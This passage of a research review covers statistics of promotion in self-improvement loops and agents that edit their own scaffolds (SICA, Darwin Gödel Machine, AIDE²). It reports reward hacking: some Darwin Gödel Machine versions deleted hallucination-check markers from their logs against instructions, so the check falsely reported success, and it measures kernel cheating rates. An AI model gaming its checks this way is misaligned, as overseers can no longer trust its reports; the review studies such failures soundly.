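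In the pre-registered runs, luck inflated the champion's selection score more over time. By cycles 11 to 20, the champion's gain over the starting instruction was larger on selection score than on held-out accuracy, by 13.6 points with 16 tasks and 1.7 points with 256. Later promotions overstated their gains less than the model predicts for fresh tasks (5.2 points rather than 9.7 with 16 tasks). This is consistent with lock-in, since a challenger has to beat the champion's inflated score to show any gain.

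It is less clear how many good challengers the loops rejected. In a group of earlier runs, the share of challengers that beat the champion on the selection set fell from 61 per cent in the first cycle to 1.7 per cent in cycles 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out tasks fell only to 16 per cent, so the loop seems to have rejected many improvements, though most were so small that they may not have been real. Only 2.3 per cent of challengers in those later cycles gained more than 1.8 points, which is about the standard error of the held-out measurement.

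Drawing new selection tasks in every cycle would prevent lock-in, but it can make the result worse. Hu and Tang tried it on TREC with 64 tasks per cycle and three runs. With new tasks, the loop made 33 promotions instead of 16, and 39 per cent of them were harmful, compared with 25 per cent when it reused tasks. The final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most edits do harm, a champion with an inflated score may keep out more bad challengers than good ones. This was a small exploratory test, and the runs with new tasks also had fewer valid challengers per cycle.

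### PACE: promotion as a bet

Another way to prevent false promotions is to require stronger evidence. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that compares the champion and the challenger on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both are right or both are wrong. The remaining tasks are a series of bets on the challenger:

```
wealth = 1
for each task where the two versions differ:
    if the challenger is right: wealth = wealth * 1.5
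    else:                       wealth = wealth * 0.5
    if wealth >= 20: promote the challenger and stop
reject the challenger if the tasks run out
```

Each bet stakes half of the current wealth. Eight straight wins are enough for promotion, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. One loss halves the wealth and raises the requirement to 10 wins. Two losses raise it to 11, and three to 13.

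The threshold of 20 limits false promotions to 5 per cent per challenger. If the challenger is no better than the champion, it wins each differing task with a probability of at most one half, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible without an advantage. The limit holds however often the loop checks the wealth, so the loop can stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the result and stops at the first favourable one.

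The 5 per cent limit applies to each decision separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless challengers could still make up to five false promotions on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee also fails if the loop first picks the best of several challengers on the same tasks, or reuses the tasks from cycle to cycle.

The fixed stake of one half also makes the test insensitive to small improvements. A challenger that wins 60 per cent of the differing tasks is better than the champion, but its wealth tends to shrink because each loss reduces it by a larger factor than each win increases it. The wealth tends to grow only if the challenger wins more than about 63 per cent. With a stake of one fifth, the 60 per cent challenger's wealth would tend to grow, but it would typically take about 150 differing tasks to reach 20.

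ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that used edited prompts to solve mathematics and science questions. The selection set had 40 tasks. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on a separate set of 120 tasks stayed the same or fell.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so a single edit removing it would bring a large gain. Over five runs per model, the keep-if-better rule made three or more promotions per run on average, and 30 to 42 per cent of them were false. In every run, PACE promoted only the edit that removed the instruction. Final accuracy was about the same under both rules for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, but the keep-if-better results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. PACE also used about 18 per cent fewer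 evaluations because it could stop early.

In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts. Over three runs per model, the keep-if-better rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72 to 100 per cent were false. Under this rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy and the largest had no net change. PACE made at most one promotion on any model across its three runs, and accuracy barely changed.

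Betting contributed little to this success of PACE. In both experiments, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks gave nearly the same results. When the harmful instruction was milder, removing it was worth 18 points. PACE gained only 14 of them, while keep-if-better gained all 18.

### Why stricter rules did not win whole runs

Hu and Tang's pre-registered study included three stricter rules. The McNemar test promotes the best challenger only if chance would produce a lead that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Select-then-confirm picks the best challenger on half of the tasks and promotes it if it also beats the champion on the other half. The calibrated threshold follows their model, with μ and s estimated from earlier runs. The table shows total promotions and average gains over eight runs on TREC with 16 tasks.

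| Rule | Promotions, 1.5B model (harmful) | Real gain, 1.5B model | Promotions, 7B model (harmful) | Real gain, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 22 (4) | 13.7 points | 19 (3) | 14.0 points |
| Select-then-confirm | 10 (0) | 15.8 points | 10 (1) | 7.6 points |
| Calibrated threshold | 12 (1) | 12.4 points | 15 (3) | 11.5 points |
| McNemar test | 2 (0) | 6.3 points | 1 (0) | 1.8 points |

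Using the McNemar test led to no harmful promotions but missed most of the available improvement. Across all four combinations of model and job, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it. The standard errors were 1.1 and 1.2 points, so neither rule was clearly worse overall, but neither showed any sign of the benefit Hu and Tang had expected.

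Hu and Tang tested PACE itself on isolated decisions, each with fresh tasks, rather than in the pre-registered runs. With 16 tasks, keep-if-better lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while PACE, which rarely promoted a challenger, raised it by 0.02. With 128 tasks, both rules raised accuracy by about half a point per decision. Exploratory runs of 20 cycles also included a variant of PACE that adjusts its stakes. On TREC with 64 tasks, this variant gained 16.0 points with the smaller model, compared with 17.8 for keep-if-better. With the larger model, it gained 5.9 points, compared with 15.4 for keep-if-better, but each rule had only three runs.

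The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different outcomes in different kinds of runs. ZayxShawn mainly counted false promotions, in runs that offered either one large improvement or none. A strict rule does well in such runs because there are no small improvements for it to reject. Hu and Tang compared final accuracy in runs with several real improvements, some too small to prove on 16 tasks. The keep-if-better rule made more mistakes in those runs, but its good promotions outweighed them.

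They disagree about how much harm false promotions cause. Hu and Tang's exploratory runs on Banking77 also lost accuracy under keep-if-better, by 5.4 points with 16 tasks, but the loss did not reappear in the pre-registered runs. A false promotion often changes almost nothing, so a high rate of them doesn't necessarily ruin a run.

A stricter rule is therefore most useful when a bad promotion does a lot of harm, for example because each promotion adds code that someone has to maintain. If the only goal is the best final version and the loop can return to earlier ones, missing real improvements may do more harm than making some bad promotions.

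### From prompts to code

Both studies edited prompts rather than code, but they scored each answer as right or wrong, so the statistics apply directly to code with pass/fail tasks. A loop with a benchmark like SATLUTION's 400 instances is closer to the 256-task case than to the 16-task one, if its score counts solved instances. If a program's answers never vary, repeating the same tasks gives the same result, so only new tasks can expose a lucky score. Running time adds another kind of luck because it changes on every run, even when the answers don't.

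Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in the evaluation for *Accelerate Bench*, where agents have to speed up 32 scientific programs. They ran each unmodified program through the evaluation once. The measured speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, although the true value was always 1. A loop that keeps any version with a measured speedup above 1 would have promoted some of these unchanged programs.

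The winner's curse applies here too. If 16 challengers are exactly as fast as the champion and each comparison has a standard error of 2 per cent, the best of them will look about 3.5 per cent faster on average. Averaging nine independent comparisons for each challenger would cut the apparent gain to about 1.2 per cent.

For a benchmark of software speedups, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, had an agent set up a warm-up for each task and run repeated tests to tell real speedups from noise. A person then used the results to approve or revise the measurement procedure. But repetition helps only with errors that change from run to run. If the champion ran on a quiet machine last week and the challenger runs on a busy one today, repeating today's measurement will not correct the difference. A loop can avoid this by timing the two versions side by side and requiring a clear lead:

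```
repeat R times:
    time champion and challenger in random order, each in a fresh process
    d = log(champion time / challenger time)
lower = average(d) - t * standard_deviation(d) / sqrt(R)
promote if lower > log(1 + margin)
```

Here t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on R and the confidence level. If ten pairs give an average speedup of 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.8 per cent, so the challenger passes a required margin of 1 per cent. With three pairs and the same average and standard deviation, the lower limit is below zero and the challenger fails. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) similarly tests complete sets of repeated timings for significance instead of comparing two averages.

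The champion and challenger also have to be measured under the same settings. When Liu and colleagues ran one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, under four combinations of build and runtime settings, its speedup ranged from 0.29 to 2.12. In another case, a fluid simulation took 11 minutes with the default number of threads and 1.5 seconds with four. An agent that changes such a setting may have found a real improvement, but if the setting changes by accident between measurements, the difference in speed doesn't show whether the code is better.

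Timing the champion again in each cycle also prevents one unusually fast run from blocking better challengers indefinitely. This can happen in the simple loop at the start of the report because it stores the champion's old score. If several challengers compete, the loop should also time the winner again before promotion, because the measurements that selected it are biased in its favor. Neither step corrects for luck in the choice of tasks. That requires testing on tasks outside the selection set.

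Each new version has to beat the champion, not just the version before it. Liu and colleagues compared 70 pairs of successive correct versions in which the code had changed. In 36 pairs, the newer version was faster than its predecessor, but only 26 of those newer versions set a new record. Most versions were timed only once, so some of those records may be luck.

PACE could also work with timings if each task on which the challenger is faster counts as a win. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found in simulations that such win rates stay informative where time limits do not. A time limit separates two programs only if it falls between their running times. But a win rate ignores the size of each difference. A SAT solver that is one second faster on 300 formulas but times out on 20 that the champion solves would win easily despite a much worse PAR-2 score. The test and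 the promotion rule should therefore use the score the loop is meant to improve.

#### Random seeds

For programs that train a model, as in autoresearch, the result also depends on the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares a new model design with a standard one using three seeds. The differences in validation loss were −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064, where negative numbers favour the new design. A loop that trained each design once would have promoted the new one with two of the seeds and rejected it with the other. The average difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so even three seeds are too few to tell which design is better. Against a weaker design, the differences were −0.0615, −0.0660 and −0.0716, and one run of each design would have been enough.

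Using the same seed for both versions did not remove the problem, because an edit can change how the whole training run develops. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends repeating the unchanged recipe with different seeds before testing any edit. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. A loop can set its minimum margin by repeating the champion in this way.

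#### The cost of a minimum margin

A margin large enough to exclude noise also excludes small real gains, some of which become large later. Liu and colleagues found that loading certain libraries only when needed made a quantum circuit simulator 1 per cent faster. After another edit let the simulator do most of its work without those libraries, the same change made it about 6.4 times as fast. A loop with a 2 per cent margin would have rejected the library change on its own, as it would have rejected the evolved mapper in ABC.

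More measurements allow a smaller margin, but they can become expensive when the program under test is itself an agent. Such a challenger may choose a different approach on every attempt, so its results vary far more than the running time of a fixed program. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) measured this by having agents optimise the same kernels repeatedly. The smallest speed ratio that a paired comparison can reliably detect is:

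exp(2.8 · √2 · σ / √n)

Here n is the number of kernels and σ is the standard deviation of the log speedup between repeated attempts, not the σ in Hu and Tang's model. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With 40 kernels, one agent's σ of 0.41 gives a ratio of 1.3, and another's σ of 1.09 gives 2.0. Detecting a 10 per cent improvement would take about 290 kernels for the first agent and about 2,050 for the second.

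## Agents that edit their own scaffold

In the loops described so far, promoting an edit doesn't change the agent that writes the edits. If SATLUTION promotes a worse SAT solver, the Claude models in Cursor can still read the logs and write the next change as well as before. When an agent edits its own scaffold, the promoted version writes the next challenger, so a bad promotion can make later edits worse too.

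An agent might shorten the test logs it reads to save tokens. If the cut removes error messages, the agent solves fewer benchmark tasks and gets worse at finding out why, because it reads the record of its own failures through the same code. In the worst case, an edit breaks the agent's file-editing tool, and it can't make any further change, including the repair. A good promotion can improve both the agent's benchmark work and its later edits to itself. For example, an agent that gains a tool for replacing three lines, instead of rewriting the whole file, makes fewer mistakes in both.

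### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, April 2025) presented SICA, an agent that may edit all of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools, sub-agents (helpers that take over part of a task and return the result) and overseer. The overseer is a separate model call that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has drifted off the task. At the start, SICA could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands and do simple calculations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered most of it, and OpenAI's o3-mini handled harder reasoning.

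In each cycle, the loop runs the newest version of the agent on the benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. The best version so far then looks through the archive, chooses one improvement and writes it into its own code. The published algorithm has no separate check for accepting new versions, so a broken version goes into the archive like any other, but its low score keeps it from being chosen to make the next edit.

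"Best" means the highest utility, which combines correctness, cost and time for each task:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 · (1 − time / 300 s)

Costs above $10 count as $10. If the agent reaches the 300-second limit, the loop stops it and halves U. A correct answer that costs $2 and takes two minutes therefore scores 0.85, but the same answer at the same cost scores 0.35 if the agent reaches the limit. An agent that gives up immediately scores almost 0.5, so quitting scores higher than solving the task too slowly. SICA doesn't seem to have exploited this, since it solved more tasks as the run went on.

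The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects that people have checked for solvability. On a fixed random subset of 50 tasks, the original agent and its 15 successors scored 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51 per cent. The drops did limited damage because the next edit could start from an earlier, better version. With 50 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the overall rise is much too large to be luck, but many of the individual changes could be. The 53 per cent is the highest of 16 scores on tasks that guided the selection, and the experiment had no held-out set.

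Two tools make up much of what SICA built. The first, which it added soon after starting, replaced whole-file overwriting with edits to a range of lines. The second, added in version 9, is a symbol locator that parses Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. The SWE-bench score rose from 27 to 47 per cent in that version. Over the full run, the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the average time from 130 to 115 seconds. The 15 cycles cost about $7,000 in model calls, or roughly $470 each.

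A scaffold can supply a missing tool more easily than it can improve the model's reasoning, and SICA improved much less on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). o3-mini alone scored 87 per cent on AIME and 79 per cent on GPQA, while the original SICA averaged 76 per cent across the two. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

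Robeyns and colleagues hoped that as the agent got better at coding, it would also get better at editing itself, so that the gains would compound. They report no control run in which the original agent wrote all the edits, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) followed in May 2025 and included that comparison. It is named after the Gödel machine but uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. Sakana AI developed it with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia (Sakana AI, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*). *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting agent with only two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and replacing entire files. The agent may rewrite its whole Python codebase, but not the code that maintains the archive and selects parents.

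One cycle works as follows:

1. The loop selects a parent from the archive, with better chances for higher scorers.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code.
4. The resulting challenger has to compile and then show on 10 benchmark tasks that it can still edit a codebase.
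5. A challenger that passes attempts 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, one that solves over 40 per cent of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

The fourth step is a gate that discards any challenger that can't edit code, because it couldn't produce successors. Every other challenger enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent. Two ancestors of the final best agent scored below their parents, so the keep-if-better rule would have rejected both.

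After 80 cycles, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On the 50 tasks that the loop used from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, they scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent. This gain was almost a third smaller, as the winner's curse would predict. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a similar check on unused tasks for SWE-bench. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred, in their words, "significant API costs".

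The DGM added tools for viewing selected lines and for replacing an exact piece of text. It also changed its workflow so that the best agents make several attempts at a task, consider earlier attempts when writing new ones, and have a language model choose the best result. These workflow changes use more computation on each task, which the benchmark score doesn't account for, so part of the 30-point gain may have come from making more attempts.

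The new scaffold also improved other models' scores, but the size of the gain depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent and o3-mini's from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. On Polyglot, the scaffold that had been evolved with o3-mini raised two Claude models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In the first, the original agent wrote every edit, so the editor never improved, and early gains soon tapered off. In the second, the loop had no archive and always edited the latest version that still worked, so one poor edit made later progress harder. The full DGM beat both on each benchmark. The main results don't include the spread between repeated runs, which could be large because a lucky early edit can affect all later edits.

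These scores come from models of early 2025. 虎嗅网's Chinese-language overview *递归自我改进* (November 2026) reports that ELITE, a newer system that modifies its scaffold, went from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. The DGM's 50.0 per cent was on different tasks, so the two results are not directly comparable. Simple scaffolds also perform much better now because the models have improved. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 with a single shell tool solved about three quarters of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A current agent therefore has less to gain from inventing a better file editor than the DGM's first agent had.

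### Gaming the hallucination check

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce hallucination. The agent sometimes wrote a log showing that it had run a tool, such as a test suite, when it had not. It could then treat the invented result as real in later steps.

The automatic check for these hallucinations depended on special markers in the agent's logs. Some versions of the agent removed the markers despite instructions not to, and the check then reported success even though the hallucinations continued. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an explainer on self-improvement research, lists the case as an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score should measure.

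The exploit worked because the agent could edit part of the code that measured its behavior. Cheating a kernel benchmark requires a flaw in a separate evaluator, but this agent could change the evidence before it reached the evaluator. If the tool runner records each call outside the editable code, deleting a marker from the agent's own log no longer helps. The archive also keeps the ancestry of every version, so people can trace such a change to the edit that introduced it.

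### What counts as compounding

A rising benchmark score doesn't show that an agent is getting better at improving itself. Suppose a fixed editor adds two percentage points to an agent's score in each cycle. After ten cycles, the score has risen from 20 to 40 per cent, but the editor has not improved.

Compounding means that a later version produces better successors than an earlier version does, given the same model, budget and starting code. Let S(e, c) be the average held-out score of the best agent that editor e produces from starting code c, with the model and budget fixed. Version j, which comes after version i, shows compounding if:

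S(vⱼ, c) > S(vᵢ, c)

Benchmark scores compare how well vⱼ and vᵢ solve tasks themselves, while S compares what they can build. In the example above, compounding would mean version 10 adds more than two points per cycle when it edits the original code again.

The definition leads to a direct test:

```
for editor in (early_version, late_version):
    repeat several times:
        champion = run_loop(editor, same_start, same_model, same_budget)
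        record held_out_score(champion)
compare the average scores of the two editors
```

To compare an early and a late version of an agent as editors, both have to work on the same code, because a late version that edits itself starts from a better scaffold and may finish ahead for that reason alone. Each editor also has to stay fixed during its run, or the early version could improve itself until it matched the late one. The budget should be in dollars or tokens, since a late version may use several times as much computation for each proposal. The test has to be repeated because the same editor's results can vary between runs.

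One positive result would show only one step of compounding. A better editing tool might help every later edit by the same amount without leading to further improvements in editing. For self-improvement to accelerate, later versions would have to keep getting better at editing, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The score curve alone can't show whether editing ability is improving, because the remaining gains may become harder to find at the same time.

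Zhang and colleagues assume that agents with better coding scores are better at editing themselves, since editing an agent is itself a coding task. This is plausible for basic skills, because an agent that often damages files will also damage its own code. But choosing what to change in an agent requires judgement about experiments and noisy results, and fixing reported bugs tests that judgement much less. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance instead of its own score.

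The DGM's first ablation is close to the test above. Both arms had the same models, starting agent and number of cycles, and the arm with improving editors did better. This is evidence for some compounding. However, equal numbers of cycles don't guarantee equal spending, and the scores came from the tasks used for selection. The benefit may also have come from a single change, such as the finer editing tool. Rerunning the ablation with that tool given to the fixed editor would help distinguish a one-off gain from a continuing one.

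In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) also separates repeated optimisation from recursive improvement. Wen concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", but that none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### AIDE²

Weco AI, a start-up that builds research agents, has made the most careful attempt at the test so far. Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in September.

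AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a script that trains a model, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. It keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent gets a higher private score, calculated on data the research agent never sees. Each research agent has the same dollar budget for each task, so it can't win by spending more.

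The tasks covered machine learning, heuristics for hard optimisation problems, and the design of agent scaffolds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer one. Throughout the main run, the outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. The new versions didn't write the later edits, although Srikanth and colleagues describe the system as changing its own code. The main run is therefore better evidence that a fixed agent can improve a related one than that an agent can improve itself.

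The run lasted eight days without human intervention and tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Some of the seven promotions may be false, because the outer loop used the keep-if-better rule and small gains could be noise. The average accepted gain was about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 among the rejected rewrites as noise. They acknowledge that one false acceptance can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. The hidden scores did prevent other mistakes, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the champion on the public score.

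The final agent, version 85, divides its search among five strategies, such as cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and simple robust solutions. It chooses among them with a bandit rule, like the one in SATLUTION's solvers. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best solution so far with a different strategy. The original agent always continued from the highest-scoring solution, so almost all its attempts descended from one draft.

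Version 85 also reads short summaries where the original read its entire history. By the end of a run, this made prompts about 7 times smaller on one benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others, which left money for more attempts. If at least 15 per cent of attempts fail with errors, version 85 adds as many as three recurring error messages to the prompt. Another new rule was meant to avoid choosing a lucky high score, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent picked.

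Version 85 included a patch that stopped one task's scoring script from crashing on every test case if a single case failed. The repair was legitimate, but some of the increase in the private grade may have come from recovering points lost to the crashes rather than from better research. It also means that the agent's code could influence how its work was scored, which is the kind of access that the DGM had misused.

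Four benchmarks not used for selection give a better measure of the gains. They cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research codebases (FML-Bench) and a weather model (WeatherBench 2). Higher scores are better, and the ranges are one standard error.

| Benchmark | Version 0 | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
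| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The loop clearly improved its starting agent. The improved agent beat the human-built production agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, where the production agent did no better than version 0, but by little or nothing on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The weather result comes from only one task with three runs per agent. Most of the held-out gain was present by version 47. Version 85 was better on ALE-Bench, but the two versions were practically equal on the other three benchmarks.

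In a test with a larger budget, the new scaffold helped stronger models too. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with version 85, slightly more than the 1796 Claude Fable 5 scored with version 0. But on MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### The measured cheating rate

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether selection had made the agents more likely to cheat. The agents optimised GPU kernels for a speed test, and the researchers then put those kernels into programs that train models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2 per cent faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

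By this measure, the failure rate fell from 55 per cent for version 0 to 39 per cent for version 47 and 32 per cent for version 85. Weco's production agent was at 39 per cent. These figures come from 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The fall from 21 failures for version 0 to 12 for version 85 is encouraging, but the production agent failed on 15, only three more than version 85. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of the July announcement, gives somewhat higher rates of 63 per cent for the first version, 34 for the last and 42 for the production agent.

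"Cheating rate" is a loose name for this measure, because an honest kernel can also fail inside a larger program, as the *FastKernels* results showed. The fall in the rate shows that the later agents wrote kernels that worked more reliably in use. It is unclear how much of the fall came from a reduction in deliberate exploitation, or which of the seven rewrites caused it.

### The ignition test

Weco's July announcement set out levels of self-improvement. As Noqta describes them, Level 1, "Net Positive", requires sustained gains that carry over to new tasks, under a fixed budget and against a fair human baseline. Level 2, "Ignition", requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements than the one before it. Weco claimed only Level 1.

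Srikanth and colleagues tested for ignition by putting version 47 in charge of the outer loop. Three runs used version 47 as the editor and three used Weco's production agent. All six started from version 47's code and lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the production agent, so version 47 didn't produce better successors. Its runs reached their final range of grades after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

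The test also compared version 47 with the production agent rather than with version 0, the start of its lineage, so it could have missed an increase in editing ability within the lineage. If version 0 were a much worse editor than the production agent, matching it would be considerable progress. The final grades are also close to the main run's 0.778, which may mean that Gemini 3 Flash had little room left to improve on these tasks. In that case, the speed of improvement would be more informative than the final grade.

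More repetitions would answer these questions, but they would be slow. At the pace of the main run, the six runs of 50 steps would take 24 days one after another, not counting held-out testing. So far, AIDE² has shown gains in task performance but not compounding. Its results also weaken the assumption that such gains imply compounding, since version 47 matched or beat the production agent on all four outside benchmarks but had no clear advantage as an editor.

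### Scaffolds against extra attempts

Improving a scaffold uses a lot of computation, which an agent could also spend on solving the tasks directly. Wang and colleagues compared the two uses at equal budgets on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With three models, they gave each method five rounds:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original scaffold and chooses one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts, each of which can learn from the one before.
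- Scaffold evolution revises one scaffold for all the tasks after each round.
- Scaffold revision per task adapts the scaffold to a single task between attempts.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. In the first column, the agents had no access to the tests that decide whether a solution is correct. In the second, they could use these tests for feedback and to choose an answer.

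| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Scaffold revision per task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Scaffold evolution did worse than simply trying again. Without tests, it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent. The second column overstates the gap with parallel sampling, which could return whichever of its five attempts passed the tests. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, scaffold evolution reached 79.0 per cent and parallel sampling 82.0, a difference of about three tasks.

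This comparison leaves out a potential advantage of evolving a scaffold, which is that an agent can reuse it on new tasks. Evolving a scaffold for five rounds on 45 tasks takes 225 attempts, not counting the work of revising it. After that, each new task needs one attempt, while parallel sampling needs five. If both solved new tasks equally well, evolution would have used fewer attempts in total by the 57th new task.

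Wang and colleagues found no such benefit. They evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2 per cent both before and after evolution. The changes seem to have helped only with tasks already used in the loop.

Five rounds is a short search, though. The DGM ran for 80 cycles, and AIDE² had accepted only one of its seven rewrites by step five. *Evo-Bench* (2026) found that two models produced steadily better scaffolds as the budget grew from 24 hours and 10 cycles to 48 hours and 20 cycles. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that a scaffold's advantage is largest early on and shrinks as agents get more computation per task. 虎嗅网 reports that in *RSI Tax*, verification took 74.8 to 93.6 per cent of the cost and simple baselines saved about two thirds of the tokens.

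The type of task also matters. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most solvable tasks in Terminal-Bench, so the remaining failures depend more on the model. They therefore turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. An agent that could revise its memory, skills and tools during the game scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for repeated refinement under a fixed scaffold. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Both methods had the same limit on actions.

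The agents wrote tools such as `frame_diff`, which helped them understand how the game was changing. Revising memory alone helped less, with scores of 59.3 and 25.9. In a second set of games, where both methods had 12 hours, revising the scaffold brought smaller gains of 13 and 9 per cent. The results show that changing the scaffold can be a better use of computation than repeated attempts when the existing tools don't suit the task. However, these agents adapted to one game at a time, so we can't tell whether their new tools would work elsewhere.

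None of these experiments tests compounding. On Terminal-Bench, a separate agent with a fixed design wrote the scaffold edits, so a better scaffold couldn't improve the editor. The results still cast doubt on compounding, because if evolved scaffolds don't beat extra attempts on new tasks, there may be no real improvement to compound. AIDE² partly answers this doubt, since it gave every version the same dollar budget and still found gains on held-out tasks.

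### RSI Bench

A different way to judge the prospects for self-improvement is to ask how well agents do AI research in general. On 2 December 2026, Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, released 45 research tasks in 10 areas, from choosing training data to making models run faster. An agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100 GPU (or the equivalent on several GPUs). It can experiment freely, and a hidden test then scores its final submission:

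score = (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

In one task, the baseline solves 11 per cent of the problems. An agent that raises this to 74 per cent gains 63 of the remaining 89 percentage points, so it scores 71 per cent.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, closed 29.7 per cent of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4 per cent. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pre-training. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

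Their conclusion is about AI systems that improve the whole process of building AI, and the low scores are relevant evidence for it. An agent that can hardly improve pre-training is unlikely to build a much better base model by itself. But an agent that edits only its scaffold doesn't need to do pre-training. It could be poor at most of the 45 tasks and still be good at improving its own search policy or context management.

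RSI Bench also measures a model's current ability, not whether that ability grows through use. Each model makes three independent attempts at every task, and nothing it builds in one attempt is used as the editor in the next. A high score therefore would not prove that improvements compound, since an excellent researcher might never become better at improving itself, and a weak editor could still compound from a low starting point.

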